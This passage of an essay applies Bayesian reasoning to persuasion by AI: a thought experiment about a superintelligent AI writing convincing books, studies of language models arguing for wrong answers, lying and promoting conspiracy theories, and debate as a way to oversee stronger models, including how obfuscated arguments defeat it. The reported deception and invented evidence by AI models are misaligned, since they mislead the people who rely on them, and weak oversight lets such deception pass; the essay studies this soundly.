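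The "strength" of the AI's argument is also ambiguous. It could mean the likelihood ratio the argument would have if a curious inquirer had found it, or the likelihood ratio of the fact that this AI wrote it. If you use the AI's ratio, dividing by the expected strength changes nothing, because the AI would have written a book in any case, so by Turing's result the expected ratio is 1. If you use the inquirer's ratio, dividing can give the wrong answer. If you expected an argument that would be worth 1,000 from an inquirer and found one that would be worth 2,000, the commenter's rule would double your odds. That is correct only if the AI is twice as likely to write a book this good when the religion is true as when it is false. If the quality of its books varies only because some doctrines are easier to make convincing than others, your odds should stay the same.

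Another commenter argued that when a book is more compelling than you expected, the evidence may be better than you expected, the author more skilful, or both, and you should divide the surprise between them according to how uncertain you were about each. If your uncertainty about both follows a bell curve and is equally wide, you should credit half of the surprise to the evidence. If your uncertainty about the author's skill is ten times as wide, you should credit only about 1% of it to the evidence. People have very little idea how skilful a superintelligent author would be, so even a book that astonished you should barely change your mind.

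The user replied that the AI knows how much you intend to discount its arguments and can always make them convincing enough to overcome the discount. But if you know this, you also expect its book to seem more convincing than you could have imagined, so you learn nothing when it does. The AI can move a careful reader only if the reader has underestimated it. Someone who was sure that the author was ordinary would go from 1% to 34%, and would be reasoning correctly from that belief. The commenter who gave the "change nothing" answer pointed out that the AI would then have deceived that reader, and that the reader wouldn't have deceived himself. You can't deliberately underestimate an author, because you would know that you were doing it.

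### Expecting to be convinced

The reader who was at 39% and could expect to be at 49% had broken a law that Yudkowsky calls *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. It states that your present probability must equal the average of the probabilities you might have after looking at the evidence:

$$P(H)=P(E)\,P(H\mid E)+P(\text{not-}E)\,P(H\mid \text{not-}E)$$

Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of many women accused of witchcraft. If an accused woman ran away, her accusers took this as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had kept her from escaping. But if running away makes guilt more probable, staying must make it less probable. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* adds that the expected changes in probability must cancel out, so a small chance of strong evidence for a claim must be balanced by a large chance of weak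 evidence against it.

Suppose you give Zoroastrianism a probability of 1% and think the book has a 95% chance of taking you to 90%. Your average probability after reading it will then be at least 85%, far above your current 1%. If you expected to update correctly, you could give at most a 1.1% chance to ever reaching 90%, because 1.1% × 90% is about 1%.

*Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* gives another way to see what is wrong. If a claim starts at 50% and evidence would raise its probability to 60% on average when the claim is true, that evidence must lower it to 40% on average when the claim is false. But whether or not Zoroastrianism is true, you expect the AI's book to raise your confidence in it.

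A commenter concluded that the reader in the story is irrational from the start, because he expects to disagree with the book after reading it and also expects to agree with it. The user answered that he disagrees with it now and expects to agree with it later. There is no contradiction in that. You can foresee that you will believe something without thinking that you will be right. But it does break the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984:

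$$P_{\text{now}}(H\mid P_{\text{later}}(H)=r)=r$$

As Tal and Comesaña put it, you must treat your future self as an expert. If you did that in the library, you would have to become a Zoroastrian as soon as the dice stopped, before you had read a word. Even before the throw, your religious beliefs would depend on which books were on the shelf. If every book was certain to make you 90% confident in its doctrine, you would have to give each of the twenty doctrines a probability of at least 4.5%. If somebody added a second Zoroastrian book, you would have to give Zoroastrianism at least 8.6%.

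Other cases cause the same trouble. According to *Reflections on Reflection* (1994), the philosopher David Christensen and others attacked the principle for its unpalatable consequences. One of Christensen's examples is a drug that makes people confident they can fly. If you learn that somebody has put it in your drink, you should expect that you'll soon be confident you can fly, but you shouldn't be confident of it now. Van Fraassen (1995) noted that most of the critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that he would lose his judgement when he heard the Sirens.

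The usual response is to restrict the reflection principle. Spohn, in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023), describes the original version as about learning, or about favourable changes of belief in general. Rachael Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection* (2009), argues that you have to obey the principle only if you are certain you will update by Bayes' rule on true evidence, and proposes an approximate version for people who are not quite certain.

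A little uncertainty about whether you will judge a book correctly can matter a lot. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the book works like a drug, raising your credence in its conclusion to 90% whether or not the conclusion is true. Otherwise you will judge the book correctly, and in that case there is a 1% chance that it raises your credence to 90%. If your credence is now 1% and a perfect predictor tells you that it will end up at 90%, you should raise it to only 8%.

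Tal and Comesaña quote the philosopher Roger White, who connected the slogan "evidence of evidence is evidence" with this kind of foresight. He thought that if we are now justified in believing that we will soon be justified in believing something, we are already justified in believing it. That may well be right, but it wouldn't help the person about to read the AI's book, because she has good reason to think that she will be convinced but hardly any to think that she will be justified.

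### Whether the book is more like an argument or a drug

A book, unlike a drug, works by giving you premises and conclusions to consider. One commenter said the AI might write a book that left you able to allow for its author's bias, or one that turned you into a believer as if you had pressed a button. Another doubted that people could keep updating correctly while something much cleverer was trying to stop them.

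You can trust your new belief as a guide to the truth only if you would have been less likely to form it if it were false. Having considered reasons for it isn't enough. At least nineteen of the twenty books fail this test as badly as the drug does, even if you think carefully about every step and accept it. If Zoroastrianism is true, the reader of the Zoroastrian book has a valid argument for it, and you might say that he has learned something the other readers haven't, but he can't tell this by introspection.

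The book and the drug differ most clearly in what happens afterwards. Someone who remembers taking the drug can reason that it makes everybody feel able to fly, and so decide not to jump off a roof. The convert also remembers how the AI wrote his book, but he keeps his belief. A commenter argued that a rational person in his place would conclude that the belief probably had no basis and give it up, so the AI must have damaged the convert's reasoning. If so, the story doesn't support the user's claim that somebody can deceive himself and remain mentally consistent.

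The convert may have made only an ordinary mistake, though. He says he took the AI's intentions into account by starting with a very low probability, which the evidence in the book then overcame. But his low starting probability allowed only for how unlikely Zoroastrianism was. He still gave the arguments the weight they would have had if a curious inquirer had found them. People make this mistake without help from a superintelligence. The user thought a determined person could convert himself by moving to a monastery in Tibet, arguing with the best monks every day and reading nothing that contradicted them. That seems plausible, but it shows only that people can make themselves believe things, not that doing so is reasonable.

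### Whether to read it at all

If you can't trust yourself to ignore how convincing the book is, you may be better off not reading it. Scott Alexander defends a similar view in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*.

When he was young, Alexander read pseudohistory such as Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, and it seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so obviously correct that he couldn't understand how he had ever believed Velikovsky. The rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him again, and so on for several more rounds. He escaped by reading other crackpots. Some were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories couldn't all be true, since the story of Noah's flood couldn't preserve the memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander had in effect read several books from the library. He concluded that he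 was gullible about ancient history, and he now accepts what professors of archaeology believe. If somebody shows him a good argument that the historians are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but won't change his mind.

He calls this the correct Bayesian response, because false arguments in this field sound as convincing to him as true ones. He goes slightly too far when he says he won't admit even the slightest possibility that the argument is right, because a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change the probability that it is.

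Alexander still trusts his own reasoning in most cases, and makes an exception for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. But he thinks taking ideas seriously is nearly always the wrong strategy for most people, because politicians and swindlers could argue them into anything. Most people therefore sensibly refuse to be convinced of anything that sounds "weird".

He admits that this has a drawback, since in some circles "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird. People who never learn to ignore arguments are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but he thinks they are also the only ones who can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong.

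Suppose you hear arguments for 100 surprising claims, of which 5 are true. You find 80% of the arguments for true claims convincing, and 60% of those for false ones. So you find 61 arguments convincing, 4 for true claims and 57 for false ones. A convincing argument should raise your probability for its conclusion from 5% to only 6.6%.

| | Acting on a true claim gains 5 units | Acting on a true claim gains 20 units |
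|---|---|---|
| Act on every convincing argument | −37 | +23 |
| Ignore all the arguments | 0 | 0 |
| Go to 6.6% and act only if it is worthwhile | 0 | +23 |

In both columns, acting on a false claim loses 1 unit. The person in the bottom row does best because he acts on a claim only when he would gain more than about 14 times as much if it were true as he would lose if it were false. If you can't do that, ignoring the arguments is the better policy when little depends on the true claims, but a bad mistake when a lot does, as with the claim that surgeons should wash their hands.

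The AI's books have a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1, so you miss hardly any evidence about religion by ignoring them. Refusing to read one doesn't conflict with Good's theorem that free information never has negative value, because the theorem applies only to people who update correctly. Skyrms proves the theorem by writing out the value of choosing an act after seeing the evidence, then using Bayes' theorem to rewrite the later probabilities in terms of the present ones. It follows that choosing after looking can't be worse than choosing now. If your later probabilities won't come from Bayes' theorem, he can't rewrite them this way, and the act that seems best to you after reading may be one that you have good reason to avoid.

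For example, suppose that practising Zoroastrianism gains you 10 units if it is true and loses you 1 unit if it is false. If you think it is 1% likely to be true, you expect to lose 0.89 units by practising, so you don't. Reading the book would be harmless if your probability stayed at 1%. But suppose the book has a 95% chance of raising it to 90%, after which you would start to practise. By your present probabilities, you should then expect to lose about 0.85 units by reading the book, and you should be willing to give up as much as that to avoid reading it, even if it is free. Once converted, you would expect to gain 8.9 units by practising and be very glad that you had read the book.

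You may be able to read the book safely if you first arrange for someone to restrain you, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens. You could let a friend decide whether you may act on anything you come to believe, even if you object. You might still end up with a false belief, but you would be less likely to act on it.

Refusing to read can also keep someone from correcting a mistake. The convert won't read the atheist book because he is sure the AI meant it to mislead him, and he thinks no further true information is likely to change his mind. Given what he now believes, this is as reasonable as your refusal to read the Zoroastrian book would have been. Both of you would keep whatever beliefs you had when you stopped reading.

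It is therefore safer to refuse because of what you know about the author than because the conclusion sounds weird. Another commenter on the library described watching one documentary that seemed to prove that Oswald killed Kennedy and then another that seemed to prove he didn't. Someone replied that since the poisoning of the former Russian spy Alexander Litvinenko, he had filed such cases under "spy business" and treated them as unsolvable, because competent people had interfered with the evidence. He could apply that rule without first deciding who was guilty.

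The user asked whether you should also discount a book by a top Catholic theologian, who is probably smarter than you and has the best arguments the Church has found in 2,000 years. He is more like the skilled advocate than the perfect one, so a convincing book from him should raise your confidence in Catholicism a little, and a weak one should lower it a lot.

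## How often AI arguers persuade people of true and of false claims

Neither the theologian nor any current AI system can convince everybody. If one of them has convinced you of a claim, how strongly that supports the claim depends on how often that arguer convinces people of true claims and how often of false ones. Many experiments measure how persuasive AI systems are, but few measure both rates.

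### A quiz with an untrustworthy partner

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion toward both right and wrong answers. The researchers paid 888 people to take a quiz of ten two-choice questions and rewarded correct answers. Of these, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted about each question with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The human persuaders earned more when they succeeded, and Claude's instructions allowed it to lie. The quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful, but they weren't allowed to look anything up.

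Some questions paired a real answer with an invented one, such as whether Edvard Munch painted *The Scream* or *The Ballet of the Swan*. Others were true-or-false trivia or short-term forecasts. A follow-up experiment used DeepSeek v3 as the persuader. The table shows how often quiz takers chose the answer the persuader argued for, and the likelihood ratios that follow from these rates.

| Persuader | When arguing for the right answer | When arguing for the wrong answer | Likelihood ratio |
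|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| Human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek v3 (trivia and invented answers only) | 91.9% | 34.7% | 2.6 |
| Human (same types of question) | 89.8% | 28.2% | 3.2 |

If Claude was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and you know only that somebody ended up agreeing with it, the probability that they were right is 66%. For a human persuader, it is 71%. Agreement with Claude is weaker evidence because it outperformed the humans by only 3 percentage points when arguing for right answers, but by 10 when arguing for wrong ones. Liu and colleagues think this asymmetry may be partly because the humans had already brought 85% of people to the right answer, which left Claude little room to do better. In general, once an arguer convinces nearly everyone of true claims, it can become more persuasive only by convincing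 more people of false ones.

These ratios include people who would have given the same answer without Claude, so they don't show how often the new answer is right when Claude changes somebody's mind. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. (The 82.4% is lower than the 88.6% in the table, presumably because the "right" answer to a forecasting question was whichever one the persuader thought more likely.) If nobody moved away from the answer Claude argued for, it corrected about 12 answers in every 100 when it argued for the right answer and changed about 15 in every 100 from right to wrong when it argued for the wrong one. It argued for right and wrong answers equally often, so only 45% of the answers it changed were right after the change.

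The human persuaders corrected 7.8 answers in 100 and changed 7.8 from right to wrong, so 50% of these changes were corrections. The difference between 45% and 50% is too small to rely on, but in this experiment a changed answer was no more likely to be right than wrong.

This is consistent with a likelihood ratio of about 2, because the people Claude converted had started with the opposite opinion, and their own opinions were 70% reliable. Of every 100 people, about 30 would have been wrong by themselves, and Claude converted 41% of them when it argued for the right answer. The other 70 would have been right, and Claude converted 22% of them when it argued for the wrong answer. Being converted therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.9 in favour of Claude's answer, but the converts' original opinions have a ratio of 2.4 against it, which slightly outweighs the 1.9.

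The 45% figure also depends on Claude arguing for the wrong answer half the time. If Claude had argued for the right answer 90% of the time and persuaded people at the same rates, 88% of the changed answers would have been right. Most people who ask a chatbot a question are probably closer to this second case.

The quiz takers became harder to fool as the quiz went on. Claude's success with wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while its success with right answers didn't fall significantly. A straight line fitted to the averages puts its success with wrong answers at 53% on the first question and 39% on the last, so the likelihood ratio rose from about 1.7 to 2.3. People who had stayed at least 80% confident of a right answer while Claude argued against it were also much less likely to follow its advice afterwards. Neither effect appeared with human persuaders. These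 were exploratory analyses of a low-stakes quiz with two now old models, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

People usually care more about their political beliefs than about who painted *The Ballet of the Swan*. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. An AI then chatted with them for several minutes, arguing for or against the theory.

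In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, the AI was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. When it argued for a theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on average, and when it argued against one, belief fell by 12.1. In the second, with ordinary GPT-4o and 814 people, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The difference between the rise and the fall was not statistically significant in either experiment. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so GPT-4o was about as good at promoting false claims as at refuting them.

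Average changes don't give a likelihood ratio, but the paper also reports how many people in the first experiment moved at least 40 points towards the AI's side. That was 16% of those who heard arguments against the theory and 7% of those who heard arguments for it. If we treat all the theories as false, a change this large has a likelihood ratio of 16/7, or 2.3, in favour of the AI's side. Smaller changes were more common when the AI argued for the theory, so by the same reasoning they count slightly against the AI's side.

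The 2.3 figure is probably too high as a measure of how well people recognise the truth. Belief could rise by 40 points only in people who started at 60 or below, and could fall by 40 only in those who started at 40 or above. The average starting belief was 55, so more people had room for a large fall than for a large rise.

People didn't seem to notice anything wrong with the arguments for the theories. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of those arguments 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the arguments against. When Costello and colleagues combined the ratings from all four experiments, though, the AI that argued against the theories scored slightly higher.

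The last experiment used newer models and 1,272 people. The instructions allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Change in belief when told to argue against it | False claims when told to argue for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |

GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued for a theory only 21% of the time when the researchers told it to. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of cases and refused to argue at all in most of the rest, so belief in the theories fell by 14 points. Suppose that people ask it equally often to argue for and against false theories, and that it always agrees to argue against them. Out of 200 requests, it would then argue against a theory about 162 times and for one about 21 times. You could be 88% sure that whichever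 side it took was right, even if you couldn't judge its arguments.

A high likelihood ratio can therefore come from the arguer as well as from the audience. The people who talked to GPT-5.2 were no more discerning than the others, but GPT-5.2 mostly refused to defend false claims. You can use this only if you know which model you are talking to and how its developer trained it.

Telling a model to use only accurate and truthful arguments can have a similar effect. When GPT-4o was given this instruction in the third experiment, with 818 people, its arguments against the theories still lowered belief by 11 points, but its arguments for them raised belief by only 4.6 points. In 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to argue for the theory, it made no real attempt to do so, and often argued against it.

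The remaining 4.6 points are a reason to doubt that fact-checking is enough, because only 6% of the claims GPT-4o made for the theories in that experiment were clearly false. In the first two experiments, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief in the theories by 10.7 and 11.5 points, nearly as much as the average conversation. The model could choose suggestive facts and leave out their context, much as the drug company could publish an accurate report of only one trial out of ten.

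### Many claims, true or not

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive. 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The issues were policies, such as whether to raise a tax, so we can't calculate how often the models persuaded people of something false. But the researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims the models made in support of their positions, mostly with an automated checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals.

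Making many factual claims worked best. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible changed people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence changed it by 10.6. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than one point, so these results differ from the case of the AI in the library, which wrote each book for one reader.

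The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would change agreement by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 for all the combinations they tested. The most persuasive combination made 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average combination made between five and six, 16% of them inaccurate.

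The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims more likely appeared because a model that has to make 22 claims in a few minutes runs out of true ones it can retrieve.

The newest experiments compared AI with expert human persuaders. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues, prepare for about eight paid hours and compete for prizes of up to £1,000. They also recruited ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and professional canvassers. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, changed people's agreement by about 14 percentage points, while the debaters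 changed it by 8.3. None of the human persuaders in the first two studies did better than the AI average. In a separate study, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, and Claude raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

The AI systems' messages were more than five times as long as the debaters' and arrived almost instantly. When the researchers limited the systems to short messages at human speed, the systems made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against the AI.

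Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People who had heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to think that their partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). This explains why GPT-4o could argue equally well for and against a conspiracy theory. If people respond to the number of claims and can't tell which are true, an AI that invents evidence can always supply more claims for either side.

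When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the same people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Unlike the AI in the library, which left its reader a convinced Zoroastrian, current systems mostly shift people's views somewhat and temporarily.

### Labels and warnings

Telling people that an AI wrote a message has little effect on how much it persuades them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which some readers of a policy message were told that an AI had written it, others that a person had, and others nothing. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference, although 95% of the people who saw a label believed it. Earlier results were mixed. The survey *Persuasion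 with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written, and another in which disclosing that an AI wrote the messages hardly mattered when they suited the reader's personality.

A label of this kind identifies the author but not the author's purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared a card that disclosed only that a chatbot was an AI with one that also disclosed its purpose and methods. The fuller card made the chatbot less persuasive, and people who saw it counterargued more and found the conversation more manipulative.

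Training can help people resist too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports this for political persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training, and an AI then persuaded fewer of them, whether its purpose was good or bad. The paper concludes that the training builds general resistance rather than an ability to tell good purposes from bad.

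Making people more resistant to an AI's arguments in general doesn't necessarily make its success in convincing them more informative. If a warning had cut both of Claude's success rates in the quiz by a fifth, Claude would have persuaded people of 71% of the right answers and 37% of the wrong ones, and the likelihood ratio would still be 1.9. As with the clerk who forgets to ring, the reports would be rarer but just as strong as evidence. A warning raises the ratio only if it reduces persuasion by a larger proportion for false claims than for true ones. The quiz takers did something similar without a warning, after some experience of arguing with Claude.

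### Adding an opponent

A second AI may be able to point out false claims that people miss. In the conspiracy experiments, everyone who had heard an AI argue for a theory then talked to a second AI, which had read the whole conversation and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the last experiment, people who had heard arguments against the theory also talked to the second AI, and those arguments kept their effect.

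But the researchers had warned people who heard arguments for a theory that the first AI might have used false information. They had also instructed the second AI to correct errors. In an ordinary dispute, the second AI might lie too.

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to work even if neither AI is honest by nature. Its basic form is simple:

1. A person asks a question, and two AI systems take different answers.
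2. They argue in turn, each seeing what the other has written, and each may attack the other's statements.
3. A judge, who knows less than either of them, reads the debate and decides who won.
4. In training, the winner gets a reward and the loser a penalty, so neither can gain except by beating the other.

The hope is that defending a lie is harder than exposing one, because a liar has to defend every statement, while the opponent has to find only one that the judge can see is false. If this is right, an AI trained to win should choose the true answer, and practice should make it better at defending that answer.

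It might be wrong, because a skilled opponent may also be able to make a sound argument look flawed. Suppose that either answer is equally likely to be right beforehand, and that the judge picks the right one with probability *a*, whichever it is. The verdict then has a likelihood ratio of

$$\frac{a}{1-a}$$

If the better arguer always wins, and is equally likely to be assigned either answer, *a* is 50% and the ratio is 1. The ratio would also be 1 with two perfect persuaders. Debate helps only if being right gives an arguer an advantage against an able opponent, and we can find out whether it does only by experiment.

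Early results on debate were mixed, but later ones were more encouraging. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that two-turn debates didn't help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Later experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, as Claude did in the quiz. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that judges, some human and some AI, were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. When the consultant was human, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a motive to bring up that evidence, like the second advocate in court.

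These comparisons depend on the consultant being wrong half the time. If the consultant were nearly always right, adding an opponent to argue for the wrong answer might make you less accurate.

Debate may also get less reliable as AI systems improve. Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how well weaker systems can supervise stronger ones in four games, including debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, for a given gap in ability, supervision in that study succeeded most often in debate, but that the success rate fell in all four games as the gap grew. The 2026 paper itself uses debate to decide which answers to reward in training. The judge sees a problem and a proposed answer, and in a debate also sees a critic's response, which helped weak judges, as the paper's title states.

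*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports less favorable results for AI judges. It describes five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with AI judges, on ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to understand. The researchers asked the judges for their opinions before the debate, to separate its effect from what the judges already knew. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and those who had been less confident benefited more. The weaker AI models didn't improve. The two papers set their judges different tasks, which may explain why their results differ.

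A rise of 16 percentage points is substantial, but people were still wrong more than 40% of the time. If each question had two equally likely answers, their verdicts after the debate would have had a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but its own test gave a p-value of 1.0, so chance could easily account for the difference.

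### Flaws that nobody can find

A debater can lose even though it knows its opponent is wrong. This is easiest to see in recursive debate, a version designed for arguments too long for the judge to read. Alice makes a claim and divides it into, say, ten smaller claims that would together establish it. Bob picks the one he thinks is false. Alice divides that one into ten, Bob picks again, and so on until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check. Six rounds narrow an argument with a million steps down to one, and the judge has to check only that step.

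This works if Bob can always find the false part. But suppose Alice claims that a number with several hundred digits is prime, when it is really the product of two huge primes. Bob knows she is wrong, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Nine of these claims are true, but Bob has no practical way to find the false one. He has a one in ten chance of guessing it, and then he has to guess again within that range. After three rounds, the chance that he has guessed correctly every time is only one in a thousand.

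Beth Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. Alice needn't know where the flaw is either. She only has to divide an easy question into hard ones. Bob could show the judge his test in this example, but in other cases he may have no such proof, for instance if he knows from long experience that a conclusion must be wrong.

The judge can't solve the problem by rejecting every argument that is too long to check. If the number were prime, an honest Alice could divide the possible factors into the same ten ranges, and nobody could search those either. The two arguments would look the same to the judge, so Bob's failure to find a flaw would have a likelihood ratio of nearly 1.

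*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each of them a probability.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They do the same with the claim she picked, until they reach one that the judge can check.

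Bob can now say that each of the ten ranges has a 90% chance of containing no factor, as you would expect if exactly one of them contains a factor and he doesn't know which. Alice has to find a range for which she can say whether 90% is too high or too low. If she doesn't know where the factor is, she can't expect to win, because Bob's odds are fair.

The paper proves that an honest estimator can beat any incorrect argument from a dishonest prover, without needing much more computing power than the prover has. Some condition on computing power is necessary, because if Alice could work out where the factor was and Bob couldn't, she could pick a range she knew was empty and correctly say that 90% was too low.

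An honest prover can win with a correct argument only if the argument is also stable, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion. Suppose a correct argument has 100 necessary steps and Bob gives each a probability of 99%. If he treats the steps as independent, he will give the conclusion a probability of only 37%. Yet Alice can't point to any step where he is wrong by more than one percentage point. She would do better with an argument that supports its conclusion in several independent ways, because small errors about each of them might not change the conclusion.

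Without stability, the method may reject true claims, but it still protects against false ones. A claim's survival is therefore strong evidence that it is true, while a rejected claim may be true but have a fragile argument. Such arguments are common in mathematics, where a thousand-line proof fails if any line is wrong.

These theorems assume that the debaters play well and that the judge is right about the small claim at the end. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for judges who make mistakes, in a setting with one AI and no opponent. The person repeatedly checks part of what the AI has claimed, and the guarantee depends on how often a false claim passes a check and how often the person does the check incorrectly. Suppose that a correctly done check catches a false claim half the time, that the person does 10% of the checks incorrectly, and that, at worst, an incorrect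 check always passes a false claim and always fails a true one. A false claim then passes each check 55% of the time and a true one 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, a false claim will pass ten checks in a row about once in 400 attempts and a true one about once in three, so passing all ten has a likelihood ratio of about 140. The ratio is this high only because false claims often fail each check, and nobody has found such checks for most of the questions people argue about.
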